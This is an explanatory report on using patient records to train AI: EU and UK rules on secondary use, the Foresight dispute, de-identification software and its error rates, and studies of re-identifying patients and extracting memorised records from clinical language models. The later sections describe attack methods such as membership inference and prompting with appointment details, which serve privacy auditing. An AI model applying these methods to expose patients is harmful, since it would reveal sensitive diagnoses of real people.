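### The European Health Data Space

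A researcher who wants records from hospitals in several European countries usually has to negotiate with each hospital. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) creates a common procedure, the European Health Data Space, for "secondary use" of records, meaning use for purposes other than treating the patient. The procedure is mainly for people who don't already hold the records.

A hospital is a "data holder" under the Regulation. It must describe its datasets for a public catalogue and supply data, normally within three months, when the national health data access body asks for them. This is a large change from HIPAA and the GDPR, which govern when a hospital may share records but rarely require it to share them with researchers.

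The researcher applies to the access body for a permit, setting out the purpose, the data needed and the safeguards. Companies as well as universities can apply. A permit can cover training, testing and evaluating algorithms for health care, but not advertising or decisions about a person's insurance or employment. The access body normally has three months to decide on a complete application, and a permit can last up to ten years.

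Applicants receive anonymised data by default. To get pseudonymised records, they must show that anonymised ones won't serve their purpose and name their lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. Developers of language models will probably ask for pseudonymised notes, because free text is hard to anonymise without removing much of its content.

The data then go to a secure processing environment, a computing system where approved users can work on the records but can't copy them out. Users may download only non-personal data. *European Health Data Space*, a guide by the software company noze, describes the permitted exports as "only aggregate outputs". A table of error rates clearly qualifies, but a file of weights is harder to classify. Users can't download the weights if they could reveal personal data, so the access body would have to apply something like the EDPB's test before releasing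 a trained model. Developers who use federated learning, in which sites exchange model updates instead of records, would also have to determine whether the updates could reveal personal data.

A developer might settle for leaving the model where it is and letting others use it there, but that would be awkward for a tool that hospitals want to run on their own notes. An environment built for health statistics may also have too few processors for continued pretraining.

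Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can reverse the decision later. A leaflet by SPMS (2025), which provides shared services for Portugal's health ministry, refers to use of citizens' data "with their consent", but under the Regulation an access body can supply the records of patients who have neither consented nor opted out. Opting out doesn't affect permits the body has already granted, so it may come too late to keep a record out of a model. Member states can override the opt-out for certain public-interest work by public bodies. If many people do opt out, the remaining records may no longer represent all patients.

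Access bodies can revoke permits and stop users from processing data. Mondaq's *The European Health Data Space Regulation* lists maximum fines of €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for some breaches, and €20 million or 4% for others.

Nobody can get a permit under this system yet. BDO's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)* (2025) explains that the Regulation took effect in 2025 but applies in stages:

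| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | The Regulation enters into force |
| 26 March 2027 | Its general provisions apply |
| 26 March 2029 | Secondary use of most data, including electronic health records |
| 26 March 2031 | Secondary use of further categories, including genetic and clinical-trial data |
| 26 March 2035 | Non-EU countries that meet the conditions can join the shared infrastructure |

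### The Digital Omnibus

The GDPR itself may change before then. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It is separate from the changes to the AI Act that Parliament approved in June 2026. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced that the member states had agreed on their negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026).

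| Subject | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Council's position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Information isn't personal for an organisation without reasonable means of identifying anyone | Keep the present definition and add rules on pseudonymisation |
| Lawful basis for AI | Confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests | Accept this, with a right to object |
| Sensitive data in AI | Add an exception to Article 9 | Allow some use, with further safeguards |
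| Scientific research | Define it in the GDPR for the first time | Keep a definition, with amendments |

The Commission's definition of personal data would have helped recipients of pseudonymised records most. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states had opposed it since February. The head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Under the SRB ruling, a recipient can already argue that data aren't personal in its hands, but the outcome depends on the facts of each case.

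The governments' April 2026 draft explicitly rejected the article on legitimate interests in AI training, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but by October they had accepted a version of it. Irish minister Thomas Byrne, whose government chaired the negotiations, defended the package as a way to reduce compliance costs and encourage innovation. Max Schrems of the Austrian privacy group noyb called the article "a digital expropriation of Europeans" in noyb's *AI* (2026). He argued that it would put AI companies' profits above a fundamental right and that the safeguards the Council had added would apply anyway.

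Hospitals would gain less from these changes than either side suggests. Legitimate interests only satisfies Article 6. The proposed exception to Article 9, at least in a paper from the presidency of the Council of the EU earlier in 2026, is limited to "incidental and residual" processing by developers who hadn't initially intended to use sensitive data. A hospital that trains a model on discharge summaries intends to use health data, so it would still need the exceptions for health care or research.

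The definition of research may therefore matter more to hospitals and their partners. In *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, Wyber (2026) notes that no EU law currently defines research in its operative provisions. In its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* of 27 November, Science Europe calls for a definition based on methods and the nature of the activity, rather than an expected contribution to innovation. Such a definition could favour a careful study of a clinical model over routine product development, even if both involve training on the same notes.

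None of these amendments is law. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a campaign site. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027 and then negotiate with the Council. He also reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text, but noyb lists Germany as supporting it.

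### Foresight and the English GP records

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, so training on British patient records needs the same two conditions. Doctors there also owe patients a common-law duty of confidence. British courts don't have to follow the SRB ruling. The European Health Data Space doesn't extend to Britain, but England already has a national system in which researchers work on records inside a secure environment.

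Researchers at University College London and King's College London used that system to train Foresight on de-identified records of about 57 million people, nearly the whole population of England. Foresight predicts the next medical event in a patient's history, much as a language model predicts the next word. Ball (2025) reports in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that the researchers built it on Llama 2, an open model from Meta.

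NHS England, which runs England's health service, made the case for access in its *Foresight AI case study*. It expected the model to help clinicians, planners and policymakers predict health outcomes after the Covid-19 pandemic, while keeping strict privacy standards. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* describes the pilot as a test of whether AI could support earlier intervention and more personalised care. The scale of the data strengthens the case for access, because a national dataset includes rare diseases and small communities that a single hospital's records might barely cover. The researchers could also use the records without taking them out of the secure environment.

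General practitioners (GPs) objected to NHS England training an AI model on patient records they had supplied for Covid-19 research. GPs are legally responsible for those records as data controllers. The joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said nobody had told it about the training. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*, the committee wrote to NHS England in May 2025 to question whether the project was lawful. It asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, Britain's data-protection regulator.

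In a statement of 4 June, Kamila Hawthorne, chair of the Royal College of General Practitioners, wanted to be sure that data "isn't being used beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). David Wrigley of the British Medical Association told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that doctors were focused on maintaining patients' trust in how the health service handles confidential data. He was unsure whether NHS England had followed the correct processes. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer carried out a review.

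The doctors complained mainly about purpose and permission, so better de-identification wouldn't have resolved their complaint. In reply, NHS England can point to the GDPR's presumption in favour of research and to its own description of Foresight as a way to predict outcomes after the pandemic. But a model that predicts any future illness goes well beyond what most GPs would have understood by Covid-19 research. The presumption also doesn't override the terms on which GPs supplied the records or their duty of confidence.

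De-identified data may still be linkable to an individual, especially if it includes a long medical history, because a particular sequence of events may belong to only one person. Medical Device Network, a trade publication, was wrong to tell readers that such a link is impossible. Ball reports experts' warnings about re-identification even from anonymised records. The secure environment reduces that risk by limiting who can query the model, but it wouldn't protect patients in the same way if NHS England later released the weights.

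The campaign group medConfidential (2025) took the dispute to the Information Commissioner in July. It argued that NHS England could not show that it had met its own decision-making obligations, and that a single line in a 2020 register of data uses didn't describe the Foresight project. The group wanted these procedures settled before the government built a planned £600 million health data research service, which would make such projects easier to run.

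According to MediFormatica, the government was planning in November 2025 to open GP data from the pandemic to research unrelated to Covid-19, despite doctors' concerns. This doesn't solve Foresight's problem, because the formal direction, as its name "GP Data for Consented Research" indicates, is for research with consent, and the model's developers didn't have individual consent from 57 million people. NHS England's page on Foresight lists the project as "currently paused", and no outcome of the data protection officer's review appears to be public.

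## Removing identifiers from clinical notes

In the United States and Europe, a hospital can share notes more freely once it has removed the details that identify patients. This is fairly easy in a coded record, where names have their own column, but in a clinical note a name can appear anywhere, perhaps misspelt. Large hospitals have far too many notes for staff to edit by hand, so they use software to find the identifiers, mask or replace them, and shift the dates. People then check a sample of the output.

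### Finding the identifiers

The simplest detectors use rules based on patterns and word lists. A pattern can match digits laid out like a telephone number, and a list of surnames will catch "Kowalski". The free program deid, which *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* introduced in 2008, works this way. Rules are most reliable when the hospital already knows what to look for. Its coded records contain each patient's name and address, so software can search that patient's notes for them. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that a London mental-health trust uses patients' known names in this way, and that its software has a precision and recall of 98%. Word lists do less well with ambiguous words such as "May", which can be a month, a name or a verb.

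A trained tagger handles ambiguity better because it labels each word of a new note according to its context. It is a small language model that learns from notes in which people have marked the identifiers. A large general model can do the same job from written instructions, with few or no marked notes.

Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, combined all three kinds of detector. The resulting toolkit runs them in parallel and removes everything that any of them flags. If one detector fails, the toolkit returns no text at all, because a crash could otherwise look the same as a note without identifiers. The language model, a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, ran on one workstation and took 7.5 seconds per discharge summary, so a hospital could use it without sending notes to another company. Burkin tuned the toolkit on nursing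 notes containing 844 identifiers:

| Detector | Share of identifiers found (recall) | Share of removals that were identifiers (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 25.7% | 87.1% |
| Trained tagger | 87.0% | 58.3% |
| Language model | 95.6% | 87.6% |
| Tagger and language model together | 98.7% | 57.1% |

The tagger and the language model missed different identifiers, so together they found more than either did alone. The tagger mostly contributed place names, but also produced many false alarms. Asking the language model to check its own findings made the results worse, because it rejected about a quarter of the real identifiers.

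In the final test, on other notes from the same collection, the full combination missed 10 of 889 identifiers, while an openly available tagger from Stanford and Penn missed 35. The 18-year-old deid missed 24, and the difference between it and the new toolkit could be due to chance. But deid had an advantage because its developers built it on these notes and gave it lists of local names. The notes all came from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC, with realistic fake identifiers replacing the real ones, so the toolkit may do better or worse on another hospital's notes.

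### Masks, surrogates and shifted dates

After finding an identifier, the software can mask it. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (2023) describes how the developers of the current version of MIMIC ran two detection algorithms over the notes and replaced anything either one flagged with three underscores. Masking is simple, but it makes missed identifiers easy to spot, because any name still visible in a masked note is probably real.

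The alternative is to replace each identifier with a realistic surrogate, a method called "hiding in plain sight". *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* (2023) describes a pipeline that finds identifiers with a program called TiDE and replaces them with invented names and addresses. If TiDE misses a real name, a reader can't easily tell it from the invented ones. Ford and colleagues cite two studies in which readers found it almost impossible to pick out the real identifiers, even when clinicians looked at altered versions of their own data.

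*A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (2025) points out that existing programs always give a person the same surrogate, which keeps the text coherent but can help an attacker spot a single missed name. If a note calls the patient Jones nineteen times and Smith once, Smith is probably the real name. Varying the surrogates would hide a missed name better but make the note harder to follow.

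Dates need different treatment, because much of medicine depends on the time between events. The usual solution is to move all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days. Moved back 11 days, admissions on 3 March and 20 March become 20 February and 9 March, still 17 days apart. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (2016) describes a shift that moved every stay in an earlier version of MIMIC to between the years 2100 and 2200 while preserving the time of day, the day of the week and roughly the season. Patients over 89 have listed ages of more than 300 years in that database.

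A smaller date shift hides less about when events happened. *Decoding the hallmarks of GLP-1RA weight-loss super-responders* (2026), a study of weight-loss drugs, used records that had gone through expert determination. Their dates were shifted 1 to 31 days earlier, so a reader can still place each event within about a month.

Date shifting also removes information that some researchers need. *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases* notes that shifting each patient's dates by a different amount makes it hard to study how patients affect one another, for example when a ward is busy. *Quantifying the effects of pseudonymisation on epidemiological research reliability* (2026) tested a stricter scheme that moves the dates of birth, death and hospital stays by different amounts. It preserves the length of each stay but changes the patient's age at admission, and a patient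 who died in hospital could appear to have died before arriving. Under either scheme, a mention of Christmas Day that the software misses in the text can reveal the shift for the whole record.

### Two missed identifiers per note

Missing an identifier is worse than removing a word unnecessarily, because it may expose a patient rather than just lose some information. The main measure of safety is therefore recall, the share of identifying words that the software finds. Accuracy, the share of all words that it labels correctly, is nearly useless here because most words in a note aren't identifiers. Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, tested a program called Deidentify on MIMIC discharge summaries. It had an accuracy of 98% but missed 17% of the identifying words. They also found that some earlier studies of language models had reported only accuracy.

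Even high recall leaves many identifiers behind. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital in Houston, in which three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an F1 of 0.918, with a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 88.3%. Stanford's TiDE, a system built to remove identifiers, had an F1 of 0.779 and a recall of 75.9%.

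The notes contained about 53 identifiers each. Removing them with 96% recall would leave 4%, or about two per note (0.04 × 53.2 = 2.1). A collection of 100,000 such notes would still contain roughly 213,000 identifiers. If the misses were random, only about one note in eight would have no identifiers left.

Most of the identifiers left in the notes wouldn't identify anyone by themselves. Dates made up 72% of the identifiers and names 22%. A stranger would learn very little from a stray date, but a lot from a surname beside a rare childhood cancer. Overall recall doesn't distinguish between dates and names, so a hospital should look at recall for each category. TiDE found every medical record number in the Texas notes, but fewer than half of the telephone numbers.

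TiDE normally uses a list of patients' known identifiers, which the researchers withheld so that every system had the same input. TiDE might have done better with the list. They also tried 49 neurology notes from the same hospital, with and without the list. On those notes, the list made little difference to TiDE's recall, and the best language model had an F1 of 0.894, only slightly above TiDE's 0.866. Language models seem to have a large advantage on notes full of local shorthand and a small one on more conventional notes.

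### Local names that nobody marked

Every system in the Texas study had trouble with identifiers that only make sense locally. In one run, Sonnet missed 211 identifiers, of which 61 were local: 38 abbreviations of institutions, such as "TCH" for the hospital, 15 names of buildings or facilities, and 8 department or clinic codes. The model's instructions listed HIPAA's 18 categories with examples, but little in them indicated that "TCH" was anything but a medical abbreviation.

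Palacios and colleagues then added four kinds of local identifier to the instructions, and Sonnet found 48 of the 61 identifiers it had missed before. Its overall recall rose from 0.958 to 0.975, but its precision fell from 0.881 to 0.807. Further instructions about what to leave alone raised precision to 0.829 but lowered recall to 0.969. The researchers wrote the new instructions after studying mistakes on the same notes, so the gain on new notes would probably be smaller. Having one model check another's work, or having several vote, didn't improve the F1 score.

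It is debatable how much harm "TCH" would do. The abbreviation adds nothing if the dataset's title already names the hospital, although the name of a small clinic might add something. Palacios and colleagues argue that the set of places a patient visits can identify them, especially alongside a rare diagnosis. They cite an earlier study of discharge data from Washington State, which included the hospital, diagnosis and attending physician but no patient names. The researcher matched 35 of 81 named people to their records using only news reports.

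The annotators had missed local identifiers too. Across the 100 notes, the language models removed 414 identifiers that the annotators hadn't marked, and the scoring counted these as errors. An expert reviewed 49 of them and judged all 49 to be real PHI. The team then re-annotated the 10 notes with the most disagreement and added 227 identifiers. On those notes, the recall of Sonnet's original instructions fell from 0.972 to 0.847. These were the worst cases, and the corrections came partly from the models' own output, so 0.847 isn't an estimate for the whole hospital, but the original 96% is probably too high.

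Human reviewers can miss identifiers. *A privacy-preserving distributed filtering framework for NLP artifacts* cites an earlier test in which 14 clinicians found between 63% and 94% of the identifiers in 130 notes. A hospital that audits a sample of its de-identified notes depends on similar reviewers.

If reviewers read 300 random notes and find no identifiers, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the notes contain one they would have noticed. To lower that limit to 0.1%, they would have to read about 3,000 notes without finding any. Burkin recommends measuring recall on each hospital's own notes, which is sensible because so much of the Texas problem was local.

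### What over-redaction costs

A hospital can raise recall by removing anything suspicious. In Burkin's final test on nursing notes, the combination with the highest recall found 98.9% of identifiers at a precision of 54%, so nearly half of its removals were mistakes. Without the tagger, recall was 96.5% and precision was 83%. The mistakes removed only 0.57% of the text that should have stayed, compared with 0.15% without the tagger.

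How much a wrong removal damages a clinical note depends on which words are removed. For example, a program that mistakes "Parkinson" for a surname deletes a diagnosis. Aghakasiri and colleagues measured this damage on 204 letters referring patients to rheumatologists in Alberta and 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. They first inserted invented identifiers where the originals had been removed. For each of several programs, a physician and a computer scientist reviewed 500 wrong removals and decided whether each had changed the clinical content. Physicians then rated the severity of the changes.

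| Program and notes | Wrong removals that changed clinical content (of 500) | Of those, high severity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, referral letters | 89 | 67 |
| Llama 3.3, MIMIC-III | 252 | 195 |
| ClinicalBERT tagger, MIMIC-III | 263 | 218 |
| Deidentify, MIMIC-III | 444 | 387 |

By this measure, Llama did about as well on MIMIC-III as the tagger and much better than Deidentify. But it still wrongly removed about 25 words or word fragments per summary. If the 500 reviewed cases were typical, about a dozen of those removals per summary changed the clinical content.

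If the software deletes a diagnosis from a summary but the code stays in the training data, the hospital's coding model learns to assign that code without any evidence in the text. The hospital could check for this by running an existing coding model on the notes before and after redaction and comparing the codes. Aghakasiri and colleagues found that this type of measure was a poor guide to the loss of clinical information in general. Its correlation with human judgements on MIMIC-III was only 0.04, because a change to the patient's history or a test result often leaves the codes unchanged. The check may be good enough for a model that only assigns codes, but not for one that writes summaries.

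### Identifying patients from what is left

Even if the software removes every identifier on HIPAA's list, the rest of the note still describes a particular person. Privacy researchers call details that narrow down a person's identity only in combination "quasi-identifiers". In the classic example, Latanya Sweeney found in 2000 that sex, date of birth and postcode together single out about 87% of Americans.

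*DIRI* (Morris, Campion and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether language models could identify patients from masked notes. The researchers trained a model to match masked notes on heart-failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York to patient profiles containing details such as age, sex, race and address. Even after the best of three masking programs had removed more than 20% of the text, the model matched 9% of notes to the right patient among several thousand.

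That 9% doesn't apply to ordinary notes. The researchers chose notes with many identifying details because their first attempt, which used an arbitrary note for each patient, was only 5% accurate. Some of the matches also depended on details that masking should have removed. In one example, the model identified a patient from age, sex and city of origin, although Safe Harbor requires removing cities. The study therefore mixes identifiers that the software missed with information that the law allows to remain.

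The later experiment at NYU Langone in New York, which produced the 0.34% estimate, focused on the second problem. Jiang and colleagues argue that a patient's identity influences three parts of a note: the listed identifiers, the medical content and incidental details such as hobbies. De-identification removes only the listed identifiers. Their invented example is a patient who "is pregnant and loves dressage". A reader can still infer, without her date of birth or postcode, that she is a woman of childbearing age who probably lives in a wealthy area.

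Researchers collected 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients and removed identifiers from them with Philter, a widely used rule-based program. They then fine-tuned a small language model to predict six facts about each patient or note: sex, borough, the year and month of the note, whether the patient's area was rich or poor, and whether their insurance was public or private. They trained the model on 80% of the patients and tested it on a separate 10%, about 17,000 people. It predicted sex with more than 99.7% accuracy and beat chance on all six facts after as few as 1,000 training examples.

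| Text given to the model | AUROC for predicting borough |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 0.50 |
| Diagnosis only | 0.59 |
| Scrubbed note | 0.78 |
| Identified note | 0.83 |

To attack an individual, the researchers took the model's likeliest values for each of the six facts, searched a patient database for everyone who matched, and picked one person from that group at random. The chance of success is

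$$P_{\text{reid}} = P_G \times \frac{1}{|\Omega|}$$

where $P_G$ is the chance that the group contains the right patient and $|\Omega|$ is the number of people in it. If the group contains the right patient 10% of the time and has 30 members, for example, the attack succeeds about 0.33% of the time. Accepting more values for each fact makes the group more likely to include the patient, but also makes it larger. Jiang and colleagues tried every combination, and the best one succeeded 0.34% of the time. An attacker who assumed the most common values, without reading the notes, would have succeeded at most 0.0091% of the time, so the notes made the attack about 37 times as effective.

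### Whether 0.34% is acceptably small

Jiang and colleagues conclude that de-identification is a "paradox" because the medical content that makes a note useful also reveals who the patient is. They point out that 0.34% of the patients in a collection the size of MIMIC-IV would be about 170 people, and that the risk is greater for patients with rare histories. They consider their figure conservative because a real attacker could use social media or a web search to narrow the group further, instead of picking at random.

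But the experiment assumes that the attacker has a database of the whole patient population, including the six facts, and thousands of labelled notes from the same hospital to train on. Someone with all that probably works at the hospital or has already stolen its records. Jiang and colleagues reply that voter lists and data breaches could supply some of this information. Voter lists contain addresses and dates of birth but don't show who visited a hospital in a given month.

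The borough scores are also weaker evidence than they look. Philter missed 8.5% of the identifiers in Burkin's nursing notes, so some of the NYU model's success may have come from place names that Philter had left in. The diagnosis-only score avoids this problem, but at 0.59 it is not far above guessing. The small gap between scrubbed and identified notes understates what scrubbing achieves, because anyone who has an identified note can read the patient's name.

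An attacker who named one person for each of the 17,000 test patients would be right about 58 times (0.34%), with no reliable way to tell which names were right. The rate would be lower in a larger population, because more people would match each set of predictions. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless apply 0.34% to the 278 million Americans who live in urban areas and estimate that more than 800,000 people are exposed, as if the rate from one hospital's database did not depend on the number of candidates.

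Ford and colleagues, by contrast, judge the risk "very low" for de-identified text in a secure environment, where researchers can't bring in other datasets to match against the notes. They multiply three probabilities: that the software misses an identifier, that an attacker recognises it among the surrogates, and that the attacker gets into the environment. They consider the last two close to zero. They also cite a review that found only six published attacks on health data, none involving clinical text. Only one of the six was on data that met a recognised standard, and its re-identification rate was 0.013%. One author works for Akrivia Health, which sells research services based on de-identified records.

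Ford and colleagues' calculation covers missed identifiers better than it covers the NYU attack, which doesn't depend on them. Their evidence on harm is also limited. They know of no patient harmed by the release of MIMIC-III, but a patient whose insurer or employer had quietly identified them might never find out. They also cite a study that found no cases of re-identification or harm from more than 90 million leaked or hacked American health records. Many of those records presumably still had names on them, so the study may have found no cases mainly because such harm is rarely traced to its source.

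The NYU experiment is good evidence that scrubbed notes aren't anonymous, but it doesn't give a realistic estimate of how many patients a stranger could identify. The risk seems acceptable for notes that stay in a secure environment, particularly if the research is useful and the notes don't describe very rare conditions. It is harder to accept for notes that anyone can download, because the hospital can't limit what people combine them with or take them back when attacks improve. The two groups disagree more about the size of the risk than about policy. Jiang and colleagues want tighter access for riskier data, and Ford and colleagues rely on controlled access to keep the risk low.

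## What a trained model retains about patients

A hospital that keeps its notes in a secure environment may still want to share a model it has trained on them. Anyone who can use the model might then learn something about the patients. Researchers audit the model to find out how much it reveals, by querying it about patients whose records they hold and comparing its output with those records.

A model can leak patient information in three ways. It can reproduce a passage of a patient's record word for word. It can reveal a fact from the record in different wording, for example by writing a new note in which the patient takes a drug for HIV. It can also be open to membership inference, which may show that a record was in the training data even if the model outputs nothing from it.

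### How auditors measure leakage

To measure verbatim reproduction, an auditor gives the model the opening of a record and compares the model's continuation with the original. The usual threshold is a run of 30 identical tokens, or roughly 20 words, which is long enough to make accidental matches rare in most text. They are more common in clinical notes because thousands of notes may contain the same paragraph about a normal examination.

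To measure disclosure that paraphrases the record, a person or a second language model reads the output and decides whether it attributes a given diagnosis to the patient. A correct answer doesn't prove that the model memorised anything about that patient, since age, sex or a list of drugs may be enough for a good guess. The auditor therefore needs a comparison group of similar patients whose records weren't in the training data, and if the model does equally well on both groups, it is guessing.

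Membership inference relies on the fact that a model usually predicts its training text slightly better than new text. Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, flagged a passage as training text if the model's error on it was below its average error on the training data. They measured leakage as

$$L = P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{in training data}) - P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{not in training data})$$

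If an attack flags 57% of the training passages and 50% of the others, the leakage is 7%. Random guessing gives 0%, and a perfect attack gives 100%.

### Early models that revealed little

The first audits of models trained on clinical notes were fairly reassuring. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) tested whether a hospital could safely release a model trained on notes containing names. MIMIC-III contains no real names, so they gave its patients invented ones and trained BERT, a small model that fills in missing words, on the altered notes. They then checked how highly the model ranked each patient's actual conditions when given that patient's name.

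For diagnosis codes, the standard model had an AUROC of 0.614, somewhat better than guessing. Ranking the conditions by how common they were, without using the patient's name, gave 0.926, so a table of common illnesses would have been a better guide to a patient's diagnoses than the model. Because including common conditions favors the frequency ranking, the researchers also tested conditions that fewer than 50 patients had. For this test they used a version of the model trained only on sentences that linked each name to a condition, which should have made recovery much easier. It scored 0.570, compared with 0.794 for the frequency ranking.

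Recovery was poor partly because only 10.2% of the notes in the experiment contained the patient's first or last name. A model trained on notes from hospitals that name patients more often might reveal more. Lehman and colleagues also tried an attack that made the model generate text. The results were "mixed", and they warned that more sophisticated attacks might succeed.

Jagannatha and colleagues trained three small models on notes from MIMIC-III and from UMass Memorial, a Massachusetts hospital system. The highest leakage on single passages was about 7%, from GPT-2, the only one of the three that writes text from left to right, as current models do. That attack required access to the model's internal calculations. Leakage rose when the researchers pooled all of a patient's passages and tended to be higher for patients with rare combinations of diagnoses.

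BERT has about 110 million weights, roughly a seventieth as many as the model fine-tuned at Yale, and larger models can reproduce more of their training text. Li and colleagues prompted two versions of Meditron, a model further pretrained on medical literature, with the first 50 tokens of clinical guidelines from their training data. The 7-billion-weight version reproduced a 30-token run from 10.5% of the guidelines, and the 70-billion-weight version did so from 21.8%. The results from 2021 are therefore a poor guide to the models that hospitals train now.

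### The Yale model's 3,192 identifiers

Li and colleagues ran the same test on Llama 3 and Med-Llama-3, which they had fine-tuned to diagnose emergency patients at Yale. Med-Llama-3 is a version of Llama 3 with continued pretraining on medical text. The table shows the share of the 10,000 training records from which each model reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens.

| Amount of the record supplied | Llama 3 before fine-tuning | Llama 3 after | Med-Llama-3 before fine-tuning | Med-Llama-3 after |
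|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.00% | 2.29% | 0.00% | 4.63% |
| 100 tokens | 0.08% | 3.89% | 0.06% | 7.53% |
| 200 tokens | 0.69% | 17.26% | 1.03% | 22.27% |
| 300 tokens | 4.17% | 23.82% | 5.18% | 25.88% |
| 500 tokens | 7.24% | 28.17% | 8.82% | 30.52% |

The models produced some matches even before they had trained on the records, probably by using standard phrases or repeating details from the part of the record they had been given. At 500 tokens, fine-tuning therefore accounts for about 21 percentage points of Llama 3's 28% match rate, and the rest isn't evidence of memorisation. Someone who can supply 500 tokens already has most of a page of the patient's record, so the rates at 50 tokens are more relevant to a stranger, although even a few lines of a hospital record are hard to obtain.

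The researchers then ran software over the fine-tuned Llama 3's 10,000 outputs to find identifiers, and checked each one against the patient's record. They confirmed 3,192, or about one for every three records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The names may not all be patients', because the researchers also counted clinicians' names, and their example of a reproduced name is a doctor's signature on a report. Clinicians' names and ages under 90 aren't on HIPAA's list. The researchers counted identifiers only for the fine-tuned model, so it is unclear how many of these the original Llama 3 would have produced from the same prompts.

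A manual review of 200 outputs found 98 sensitive details that the software wasn't set up to detect, including 19 mentions of alcohol or drug use, 34 of family members and 36 of test results or treatments. The researchers chose these outputs from those that overlapped noticeably with the original record, so they aren't typical. The reviewers also counted 30 identifiers that the software had missed, but 23 of these were the patient's sex, which Safe Harbor allows a hospital to keep. The 98 sensitive details are the more serious finding, because de-identification would leave most of them in the training data.

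Stopping training early can limit memorisation. Li and colleagues saved Med-Llama-3 after each epoch (one pass through the training records). Memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth epoch, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. After that, accuracy fell and memorisation rose further, from 7.5% of records to 11.6% by the tenth epoch. Stopping at the seventh epoch therefore avoided some memorisation without losing accuracy, but a hospital that wanted to avoid most of it would have had to stop earlier and accept a less accurate model.

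Further training on other material doesn't reliably remove memorised text either. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Meditron on medical exam questions and compared the guideline passages it reproduced before and after. Between 62% and 87% of all these passages were common to both versions, depending on how much of the guideline the researchers supplied. Guidelines are public, so nobody's privacy was at stake, but patient records might persist in the same way.

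The same study shows that models also memorise de-identified notes. Me-LLaMA, whose continued pretraining included MIMIC-III, was given 50 tokens from each MIMIC-III note it was tested on and reproduced a 30-token run from 15.3% of the notes. Llama 2, the general model it was built from, did so for 0.1%. Removing names from the notes still makes the memorised text harder to connect to a person.

A model can leak personal details even when its fine-tuning dataset is much smaller than Yale's. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) found that a model fine-tuned on a small set of medical or legal conversations could reveal invented personal details of the people in them, especially to an attacker who already knew something about the person.

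### What someone could learn from an appointment reminder

In the Yale test, the attacker already has part of the record. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, mostly from Stanford and MIT, asked what a relative, a colleague or a billing clerk could learn without it. They continued pretraining Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, on 378,035 identified notes about 26,948 patients, an average of 14 notes per patient. The notes came from 192 small family practices in 44 American states and contained about a billion tokens.

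The audit covered six diagnoses that could seriously harm a patient if they became known: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, HIV and abortion. Every patient in the training data had at least one of them. The researchers gave the model different amounts of information about a patient, had it write a clinical note, and checked whether the note disclosed the diagnosis.

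The least informed attacker knew only the patient's age, sex, marital status, occupation and number of children, which an acquaintance might know. A second also knew the patient's name, and a third knew all of this plus some of the patient's drugs, though the researchers had removed any that would reveal the diagnosis. A fourth knew the patient's name and date of birth, and the date, clinician and location of the latest appointment. Much of this could be in a confirmation email.

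| What the attacker knows | AUROC, abortion | AUROC, HIV | Mean AUROC, six diagnoses | Mean advantage over patients not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.000 |
| Public facts and name | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 | +0.020 |
| Public facts, name and drugs | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.59 | +0.024 |
| Appointment details | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.74 | +0.223 |

Public facts alone were almost useless for recovering diagnoses, but appointment details recovered some quite reliably. They also made the model reproduce the patient's records, with 95.9% of the generated notes containing at least one 30-token match. Those matching notes drew on an average of 2.8 different notes about the patient, so the details of one appointment could expose text from other visits, possibly years earlier.

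The appointment details probably worked so well because the training notes begin with them and the model was trained to continue documents. The notes don't begin with a patient's occupation or number of children. The four levels therefore differ in how closely the attacker's information resembles the training text, as well as in how much the attacker knows. The poor results for public facts don't prove that a better attack using the same facts would fail.

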